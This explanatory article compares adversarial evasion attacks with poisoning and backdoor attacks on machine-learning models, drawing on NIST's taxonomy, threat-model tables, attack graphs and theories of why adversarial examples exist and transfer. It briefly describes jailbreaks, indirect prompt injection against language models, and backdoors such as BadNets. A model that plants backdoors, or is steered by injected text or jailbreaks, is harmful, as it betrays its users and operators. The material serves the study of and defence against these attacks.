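# Why adversarial attacks are the easiest to mount without access to training data

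## The three attacks and the access each one needs

An adversarial attack makes a trained machine-learning model fail by altering its input. The attacker does not need to see or change the training data, so many security researchers regard adversarial attacks as the easiest kind for an outsider to mount. The usual comparison is with poisoning and backdoor attacks, which corrupt the model itself.

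*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, takes the typical view that poisoning and backdoor attacks require access to the developers' training pipeline, while attacks on the finished model match what real attackers can do. Much of this is right, but "access" and "easy" can each mean several different things.

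### Training, deployment and the three attacks

A classifier that reads road signs for a car goes through a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, its developers collect photographs of signs, label each one ("stop", "speed limit"), and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until a measure of error called the loss is small. In deployment, the finished model labels signs that were not in the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the stage at which an attacker intervenes as one of the main ways to classify attacks.

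Adversarial attacks happen once a model is deployed. The attacker takes an input that the model would label correctly and changes it so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change can be physical. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to mislead a sign classifier. In most experiments, attackers also limit the size of the change so that a person looking at the altered photograph still sees a stop sign. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Much of the literature calls these attacks evasion. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) also counts a prompt that gets a generative model past its safeguards as evasion. A closely related attack is prompt injection, which uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Researchers call it indirect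 when the text is in a web page or document that the model reads.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves, for example by adding photographs of stop signs labeled "speed limit". Enough of these will make the classifier less accurate overall. A few well-chosen ones may instead make it misread one particular sign without affecting its other answers, and the attacker never has to touch that sign.

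A backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. According to NIST, the first backdoor attack through training data was BadNets (2017), which added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. For the road-sign classifier, the patch might be a yellow square and the class "speed limit". The trained model then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so its developers notice nothing, but it misclassifies any stop sign that has a yellow square stuck on it. Duddu and colleagues treat backdoors as a kind of poisoning, which fits BadNets but not every backdoor, because an attacker can also plant one through the training code or the weights, sometimes with no training data at all.

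The claim that adversarial attacks are the easiest to mount without access to training data makes sense only if "adversarial attack" means an attack on a trained model through its inputs alone. NIST's taxonomy uses the term for every attack on machine learning, including poisoning, which it defines as the kind that happens during training. Under that broader definition, the claim would compare a category with its own members.

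The two stages can overlap, because some operators keep retraining a model on the inputs it receives in use. Vassilev and colleagues mention that engineers often use data from the running plant to retrain the detectors that guard industrial control systems. An attacker who imitates the signals of a faulty sensor while the system gathers this data adds to the training set just by sending inputs, and can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

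### Reading the training data and writing to it

"Access to the training data" can mean being able to see it or being able to change it, and an attacker can have either ability without the other.

Suppose the developers of the sign classifier trained it on a public dataset. An outside attacker can download the dataset but can't alter the company's copy, so they have read access without write access. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman et al., 2021) lists an adversarial attack that uses this access. The attacker trains a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target, on the same dataset, then designs adversarial examples against the surrogate and sends them to the target. Researchers say that an attack transfers when it is designed on one model and works on another.

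An attacker who can add to the training data but cannot read it is at least as realistic. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), which proposes a backdoor attack on image models, the attacker's only ability is to inject samples while the developers gather their data. The most restricted version of this attacker has no direct knowledge of the task, the model or the data, and works from public surrogate models and synthetic images. Someone who uploads doctored photographs of road signs to a site where the developers collect images would be in much the same position.

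Write access can also be partial. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a natural example, since anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures or another outside method determines its label.

Poisoning requires write access to some part of the training process. Read access to the training data helps but isn't required. An adversarial attack requires neither kind of access, but it may still require other data. An attacker who wants to train a surrogate needs auxiliary data, which the attacker collects separately and which resembles the training set. According to Duddu and colleagues, auxiliary data typically does not overlap with the training set, and attacks transfer better the more closely the two distributions match.

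In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the claim that some attackers have zero knowledge of the training data. They argue that anybody who knows what a model is for also knows what kind of examples it learned from. If a network tells animals apart, its developers trained it on pictures of those animals. The same goes for road signs, where attackers can collect similar data unusually easily because they can photograph signs on any street. An attacker facing a bank's fraud detector also knows that it learned from transactions, but will have a much harder time finding any.

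### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features the model uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat over an item means that the attacker has only a substitute for it. An attacker with perfect knowledge has (D, X, f, w). An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect similar data and estimate the parameters from it has (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The so-called zero-knowledge attacker has substitutes for all four items, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

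In the more common terms, a white-box attacker can look inside the model, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see its answers. Each input and its answer make one query. Some systems return a confidence score for every class ("stop, 94%"), and attacks that use these scores are called score-based. Others return only the final label, and attacks that rely on the label alone are called decision-based. Gray-box attackers have some level of access between white-box and black-box. A no-box attacker can neither inspect the target nor query it before attacking, and has to design the attack on surrogate models and hope it transfers to the target. NIST's taxonomy also describes attacks of this kind, in which researchers train several surrogate models without querying the target.

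Definitions of a white-box attack are inconsistent about whether the attacker has the training data. NIST's general definition gives the attacker full knowledge of the system, *including the training data*. A few pages later, in the section on white-box evasion, the same taxonomy requires only knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a critique of research on evasion, also includes the training data in its first definition and omits it from its second. A reader who saw only the broader definition could conclude that the strongest adversarial attacks depend on access to the training set.

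They don't, and the standard method shows why. It is called projected gradient descent, and in the form that Eykholt and colleagues give, the attacker starts from a slightly noisy copy of the photograph and repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y_{\mathrm{true}})\right)\right)$$

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the altered photograph after t steps, y_true is the correct label, 𝓛 is the loss and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ𝓛 shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error. The sign function keeps only that direction, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. To compute all this, the attacker needs the weights, one photograph and its label, but no training examples.

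The matching calculation for poisoning looks quite different. Bitton and colleagues describe it as a problem on two levels, one inside the other, which in symbols comes to this:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{target}}, w^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p,\, w)$$

D_p is the set of poisoned examples, D_target is the set of inputs that the attacker wants the model to misread, and w* is the set of weights that results from training on the clean data D and the poison together. The attacker has to predict the outcome of training, so the calculation uses the training set. An attacker who cannot read D must use a substitute and rely on transfer. A cruder method is to skip the calculation and insert examples with wrong labels, although NIST's taxonomy warns that degrading a whole model this way may require poisoning a large share of the data.

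NIST's stated reason for studying white-box attackers is to test a system against the worst case, and for that purpose there is no harm in assuming the attacker has everything, including the training data. But by NIST's broad definition, someone who downloads a model with public weights and knows nothing about its training data is a gray-box attacker, even though they can carry out every step of projected gradient descent exactly.

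### What the attacker can touch

NIST's taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities, separate from what the attacker knows. *Training data control* means inserting or modifying training examples. *Model control* means changing the parameters, either directly or by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. *Testing data control* means altering inputs at deployment, and *source code control* means altering the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses, which are often open source. *Query access* means submitting inputs and receiving predictions, as any customer of a cloud service does. The last item, *label limit*, is actually a restriction on whether the attacker can choose the labels of the poisoned examples.

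Matching the attacks to these capabilities gives the following pattern.

| Attack | Change training data | Choose labels | Change weights | Change code | Change inputs | Send queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, white-box | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Adversarial, black-box with queries | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adversarial, by transfer alone | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
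| Poisoning with wrong labels | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Clean-label poisoning | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Backdoor through data | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Clean-label backdoor | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Poisoning of the weights | no | no | yes | no | only for a backdoor | no |
| Backdoor through code | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The claim holds up well when adversarial attacks are compared with backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues remark that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. The attacker has to plant the yellow square in the training set and later stick one on a real sign. Adversarial attacks also depend on control of the testing data, so a backdoor planted through data requires all the access that an adversarial attack by transfer does, plus write access to the training data.

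Ordinary poisoning requires a different capability from an adversarial attack, so we can't use the table to rank one above the other. Which is easier depends on whether the attacker can more easily reach the training set or the input. If the dataset is private and the input is a sign on a public street, the input is clearly easier to reach. The answer is much less clear for a classifier that inspects parts inside a locked factory but learned from photographs its developers scraped from the web.

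NIST's taxonomy also calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because they assume no knowledge of the system and use interfaces open to ordinary users. People often cite remarks like this to argue that adversarial attacks are easier to mount. The remark does support that view, since the ordinary interface of a deployed model takes inputs and rarely takes training data. But it is based on assumptions rather than measurements, and the taxonomy also includes black-box poisoning, such as inserting wrongly labelled data.

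Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled a second table of requirements in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. For each attack, it lists what the attacker must know and be able to do under the threat models that academic papers commonly use. They wanted to compare those threat models with practitioners' survey answers. "Deployment inputs" below are what the paper calls test data.

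| Attack | Know training data | Know deployment inputs | Know weights | Alter training samples | Alter labels | Alter deployment inputs | See outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by optimisation | yes | no | sometimes | yes | sometimes | no | no |
| Poisoning by flipping labels | yes | no | sometimes | no | yes | no | no |
| Backdoor | yes | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes | yes | no |
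| Adversarial, white-box | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Adversarial, black-box | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | sometimes |

The attacker doesn't need to know or alter the training data in either adversarial row, which is the claim's premise. The "yes" under knowledge of deployment inputs is a light requirement. Grosse and colleagues explain that rough knowledge of the data may be enough, so the attacker may need only some images of the right kind rather than the victim's own.

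The table overstates the access that poisoning needs, however. It lists every poisoner as knowing the training data, but the attacker in *The Eminence in Shadow* plants a backdoor without that knowledge. The table reflects research practice, in which people demonstrating poisoning have usually given themselves the dataset for convenience. Poisoning and evasion also have different goals. Grosse and colleagues list poisoning as an attack on the model's overall performance and evasion as an attack on particular outputs. An adversarial example causes one wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged, so the ease of using stickers is little help to someone who wants to make the sign classifier useless for every driver.

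### Five preconditions against ten

Bitton and colleagues avoided that last difficulty by giving both attacks the same goal, a wrong answer on an input the attacker chooses. They used attack graphs, a tool from conventional network security. The analyst writes logical rules that state which facts must hold before an attacker can take a given step, and a program then finds every chain of steps that leads to the goal. They extended MulVAL, an open-source program, with rules for attacks on machine learning, and published two of these rules as examples. The rule for a decision-based adversarial attack has five preconditions, and the rule for a poisoning attack by transfer has ten.

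| Precondition | Adversarial attack, decision-based | Poisoning, by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is malicious | yes | yes |
| A model exists | yes | yes |
| The attacker knows the model's task | yes, at any level | yes, in full |
| The attacker can send queries and see the decisions | yes, full access | yes, limited access |
| The model is vulnerable to evasion | yes | – |
| The model is vulnerable to transferred attacks | – | yes |
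| The attacker has surrogate data | – | yes |
| The model is vulnerable to poisoning | – | yes |
| The attacker can write to the training data | – | yes, limited access |
| The attacker can write to the labels | – | yes, limited access |
| The developers retrain the model continuously | – | yes |

The difference between five and ten preconditions depends a lot on how they are counted. The first two are trivial, and without them the counts are three and eight. Writing to the data and writing to the labels could be counted as one condition. The paper also describes the poisoning attacker as knowing the statistical properties of the data, which the rule leaves out. Including it would raise the count from ten to eleven.

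A more serious problem is that the adversarial rule describes an attack that queries the target, while the poisoning rule describes one that trains a surrogate. Bitton and colleagues also describe an adversarial attack by transfer. Written in the style of their published rules, it would need six preconditions: malice, a model, knowledge of the task, vulnerability to transfer, surrogate data and limited query access. Comparing two attacks that both use a surrogate shrinks the gap from five preconditions to four. Those four are the vulnerability to poisoning, the two kinds of write access and the retraining. Together they amount to the need to get something into the training set, so the gap reflects the difference between reading and writing.

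That number doesn't measure effort, since every precondition counts as one whether it takes a minute or a year to meet. It also doesn't show how much access or knowledge each attack needs. The adversarial attack needs full query access, while poisoning needs only a little. But poisoning requires full knowledge of the task, whereas any level of task knowledge meets the adversarial attack's precondition.

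In the same paper, Bitton and colleagues also run the program on an invented company network. The adversarial attacker needs three phases: reach the prediction service from the internet, obtain query access as a client, and attack. The poisoner needs five, because the training data sits on an internal server. This attacker reaches the company's web server, takes it over through a flaw in its software, uses it to reach the internal server, breaks into the database there, and poisons the model. Bitton and colleagues assign each exploit a probability, then multiply the probabilities along each path by an impact score to get the risk. The adversarial path has a likelihood of about 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, for a risk of 0.2. The poisoning path has likelihoods of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 and an impact of 0.66, for a risk of 0.1.

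Two of the three factors that lower the poisoning attack's likelihood are break-ins unrelated to machine learning. If the company gathered its training data from public sources that the attacker could contribute to, neither break-in would be needed. The poisoning attack's likelihood would then rise to 0.35 and its risk to 0.23, slightly above the adversarial attack's risk. The adversarial attack would still be more likely, at 0.6. These figures come from fixed scales of low, medium and high, not from measurements, but they show that the adversarial attack leads comfortably in this network because its designers made the training data reachable only through two break-ins.

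Bitton and colleagues also asked eight experts in security and machine learning to compare capabilities in pairs and say which was harder to get. The experts agreed fairly well (0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). They rated access to the model file hardest, rated access to training data and labels as difficult too, and thought surrogate data and sensor data were easy to get. Sensor data here means the ability to tamper with what a sensor picks up, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign in front of a camera. The panel was small and gave its opinions in or before 2021, but it judged difficulty, which the precondition count does not measure.

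### Four senses of "easy"

The scoring scheme those experts filled in separates access, knowledge, complexity and performance. Grosse and colleagues want cost to be a separate dimension, because attackers weigh expense against benefit. Together, these dimensions suggest that an "easy" attack could be one that needs little access, needs little knowledge, takes little money and time, or succeeds reliably. The argument from training data bears directly on access and on part of knowledge, but it doesn't address money and time or reliability.

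*Access* is what the attacker can reach, such as the weights, the training set, the query interface or a street sign. *Knowledge* is what the attacker must find out, and it can be the real obstacle even when the attacker seems to have plenty of access. Eykholt and colleagues critique a published attack on software that flags suspicious look-ups of hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes a series of innocent-looking requests to cover the one that matters. This is an adversarial attack and involves no tampering with the training data. But it assumes white-box access to the detector, which hospital staff are unlikely to have, and wide knowledge of which records other people have opened. In the paper's partial-knowledge version, the attacker knows 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days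 would account for 140 requests.

*Cost* covers queries, computing time, labour and the effort of avoiding detection. Eykholt and colleagues complain that papers on evasion tend to leave out the reconnaissance before the attack, when an attacker who bombards a model with strange queries is highly visible. Costs can also be lower than a single experiment suggests. Duddu and colleagues point out that an attacker searching for one adversarial example usually throws away the model's other answers, although they would be worth money to somebody trying to copy the model.

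*Reliability* is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted, which experimenters report as the attack success rate. In the hospital case, cutting the attacker's knowledge of the log to 30% lowered success from 77% to 70% for the request that mattered and from 100% to 25% for the covering requests. Backdoors are attractive for their reliability, because the attacker chooses the trigger in advance, trains the model to respond to it, and can test the whole scheme on a surrogate. A no-box attacker using stickers needs far less access, but can't test them on the target before a car encounters them.

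## Theory: why a trained model already contains the weakness

Adversarial examples exist even in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor has to be planted. A model trained in the ordinary way on clean data classifies most inputs correctly but misclassifies others that are very close to them. Researchers call this an inherent vulnerability. For most photographs of a stop sign, there is an almost identical image that the road-sign classifier would label "speed limit", and the attacker only has to find it.

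*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a common design for image models, have adversarial examples even before training, when their weights are random. Researchers still disagree about why accurate, fully trained models have them too. Their explanations differ on what an attacker has to know, which affects how likely an outsider is to succeed.

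### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the sign classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. A total above zero means "stop" and a total below zero means "speed limit". If the attacker changes each pixel by ηᵢ, the total changes by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. With a limit of ε per pixel, the attacker can raise the score most by setting

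$$\eta_i = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

and can lower it most by reversing every sign. All the products then push the same way, and the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

In an image of 100 by 100 pixels (n = 10,000), with brightness from 0 to 1 and weights of size 0.01, changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 1.0. If the attacker chooses the signs at random instead, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only εm√n, or 0.01. The aligned change is a hundred times more effective, even though both attacks change each pixel by the same amount.

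This is why a classifier can handle grainy images but still fail against an attacker, and why training on noisy images gives little protection. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adding random noise of the same size during training lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

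To make the aligned change, the attacker needs the sign of each of the 10,000 weights. The training data matters only because it determined those weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% by changing each pixel by 0.25, which left the digits readable. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. The same attack therefore works on them if the attacker replaces the signs of the weights with the signs of the loss gradient. One such step changed an image network's classification while changing each pixel by no more than the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

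A shift of 1.0, however, changes the label only if the original score was within 1.0 of zero, and that score is also a sum over 10,000 pixels, so it can be large too. If stop signs and speed-limit signs differed by 0.1 in every pixel, in the direction of the weights, their scores would be 10 apart, each about 5 from the boundary, and a shift of 1.0 would rarely change the label. So the linear argument works only if the model relies on very small differences in each pixel, or if its weights are partly wrong. Two other explanations address these possibilities.

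### Predictive features that people do not use

The first is that the evidence is real but fragile. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well and that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

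$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if this agreement survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, so the model learns both robust and non-robust features. An adversarial example reverses the non-robust features but leaves the robust ones mostly intact, so a person still sees, for example, a stop sign.

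To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary model classified it as something else, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the model now classified as a cat would be labelled "cat". To a person, almost all of the resulting training set looks mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new model on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

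If adversarial changes were meaningless glitches of one model, the new model should have scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the false classes at random, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a model trained normally. In a harder version, they always gave images from the same class the same false class, so that every visible clue pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still scored 43.7%.

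Gabriel Goh objected that some of the visible features might leak into the new labels in the random version, and found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy. The objection is weaker against the harsher version, where learning from visible features would have lowered the score. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no predictive features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that the cause they identified may not be the only one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter meaning of "useful", under which a feature must help in several ways of learning, not just in training a classifier.

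The relabelling experiment shows that a second model can learn these patterns from the first model's adversarial examples and use them on clean photographs, so the patterns come from the kind of data as well as from one model's weights. Similar photographs should contain similar patterns, which helps an attacker who has neither the model nor its training set. The training data therefore matters more than the linear argument suggests, but the attacker needs data of the same kind rather than the developers' own copies.

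### How much data robustness takes

The other possibility was that the weights are partly wrong. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple problem in which this happens. Each example consists of d numbers, and each number is a small class-dependent signal plus random noise. The noise can be much larger than the signal, by a factor of up to a constant times d^(1/4).

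Suppose d is 10,000, the signal is +1 or −1 in each position, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use a single labelled example as its weights. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the 10,000 faint signals add up to a score of about 10,000 for a typical new example, with a standard deviation of roughly 2,600, so errors are very rare. However, the noise also makes the weights about four times larger than they should be, and an attacker can exploit their full size. A change of 0.25 per position moves the score by about 10,000, which brings a typical example to the boundary. With perfect weights, the attacker would need a change of 1 per position. Averaging 100 labelled examples shrinks the noise in the weights tenfold and restores nearly all of the lost protection.

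In the general result, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robustness to a change of ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing against the attacker. For a fixed ε, robustness therefore requires about √d times as much data.

Schmidt and colleagues found signs of the same gap in real images. A network they trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 could fit its training images even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, which was the best published result at the time.

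The theorem depends heavily on how the data are distributed. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the continuous numbers with +1s and −1s, a classifier that first rounded each input needed no extra data, because rounding erased the attacker's change. This probably helps explain why black-and-white images of digits are comparatively easy to defend. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) returns to the original noisy problem and proves that one labelled example is enough if the developers also have plenty of unlabelled ones, so the extra data needed for robustness does not have to be labelled.

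### Errors that geometry makes unavoidable

A third family of results explains the weakness without appealing to fragile features or scarce data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a search along the surface of the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

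They then proved a limit that applies to any model. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of the bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.10. With an error rate of one in 10 million, it comes to 0.23. Making the model 100,000 times more accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

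The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much a region grows when all points within a given distance are added to it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the most familiar version, in which a disc grows less than any other plane shape of the same area. On a sphere, the region that grows least is a round cap. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface has its edge near the equator. The defender therefore does best if all the model's errors lie in one cap, but even then most points are close to an error.

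Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the idea to images, treating each as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an error, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

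U_c measures how tightly the class is packed. It is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 2 for one spread evenly over half of it. When U_c is 2 and ε is 1, the probability is above 99.9%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the cube's longest diagonal is about 55, and a distance of 1 is very small by comparison.

Real photographs, however, are far from evenly spread through the cube. Their neighbouring pixels tend to match, whereas nearly every point in the cube looks like static. If a class filled only half of the range in each of the 3,072 directions, U_c would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a third of the diagonal. Experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly allow a change of 8/255 per pixel value, which adds up to a distance of at most 1.7. The theorem guarantees nothing about attacks that small on data that concentrated,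 and real photographs are probably more concentrated still.

Shafahi and colleagues recognise that the result depends on this assumption. They compared digit images enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions, and found the photographs far easier to attack. They concluded that image complexity explains the difference better than the number of dimensions. They also concluded that it is "ill-posed" to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable without specifying the data and the attacker.

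*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function generates every image from d random numbers, much as an image generator does. "Smooth" means that moving the random numbers by one unit moves the image by at most L. Under this assumption, more than 80% of images are within 2L of an error for any classifier, while a typical image has a length of at least √(d−1) after scaling. If d is 100 and L is 1, that is a change of 2 in an image of length about 10.

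This theorem covers any classifier, including a person, which makes human vision an awkward case for it. If natural images came from a smooth generator with many random inputs, some tiny changes would make people mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images do not come from such a generator. Alternatively, such changes might exist for people but be impossible to find, since no one can compute the gradient of a brain. But the changes that fool networks generally don't fool people, so geometry alone can't explain why networks are so much easier to fool.

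Recent work mostly agrees. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that real data violates key assumptions of the geometric theorems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice. Gilmer and colleagues also found an exception in their own experiments. A network designed for spheres learned the task perfectly from 50 million points and had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on one million points, it still made no errors in 20 million random tests, but it did have adversarial examples.

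In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the shape of the set of images that a network accepts as a given class, rather than the shape of the data. They started from images of random noise, adjusted each until a CIFAR-10 network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence, and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. They varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of a real class varied in only 10 to 20. If the region that a network accepts as "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is likely to be near it.

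Part of that figure may come from the method, because random noise already varies in every direction. A network that matches images to captions gave practically the same result for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom". A comparison of 18 networks provides stronger evidence, since those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to attack. That is still a correlation, and training a network to resist attacks may well also change the dimension of its regions.

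### Features that share neurons

Several recent papers look for the cause inside the network. A network often has to represent more features than it has neurons in a layer. One widely used image model, ResNet-18, computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature j has direction vⱼ and strength aⱼ, the network reads its strength as

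$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from other features. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps all push the sum in the same direction. This is the linear argument again, with features in place of pixels, and it may explain why adversarial changes look like meaningless noise to people.

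Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control the overlap exactly. When each class had its own direction, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Attacks succeeded when classes had to share directions, and the changes found by projected gradient descent matched those predicted from the overlaps with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

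The theory fits larger image networks less consistently. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, so attacks on that network must rely mostly on something other than crowding in the last layer. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and say they have not shown it to be necessary.

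Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

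An outsider can do little with this account directly, because seeing the overlaps requires the weights. But it offers a reason the weakness is so common. Sharing neurons lets a network of a given size represent more, so developers who removed the sharing would have to accept a less capable model or build a bigger one.

### Why attacks transfer between models

An attacker without the weights has to design the attack on a surrogate model. The linear example suggests why a rough copy may be good enough. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same signs as the target's for 60% of the 10,000 pixels. The changes to the other 40% push the score the wrong way, so it moves by 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. This is a fifth of the movement the target's own signs would produce, but twenty times the effect of random noise.

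Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what this depends on when the models are not linear. Two of their three factors appear in a simple approximation. If the attacker moves an input a short distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where g is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A large g means that the target is sensitive to small changes, and attacks of every kind work better against it. A small θ means that the surrogate points the attacker in nearly the right direction. At 90 degrees, the surrogate is useless.

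The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker had trained it on a different sample of data. A very flexible surrogate has a bumpy loss, and the search for an adversarial example can get stuck on a bump that the target doesn't share. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so an adversarial example that works on it is more likely to work on other models. The attacker therefore doesn't need to match the target's size or complexity, and may do better with a simpler model. Demontis and colleagues confirmed this analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using targets that ranged from linear classifiers to deep networks.

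Ilyas and colleagues attribute the similar gradients of separately trained models to shared non-robust features. They used one network to make their mislabelled datasets, then trained five other network designs on the harsher one. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones that the first network's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran designed adversarial examples not to transfer, and they were useless for training a good classifier, which also fits this explanation.

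In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, only 5% of attacks transferred when features in the data occurred independently, and each network arranged the features differently. When features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, assuming a smooth generator, two classifiers that seldom disagree must share adversarial changes for most images. Their proof shows only that shared changes exist, so an attacker who works on one model may still find a change that doesn't fool the other.

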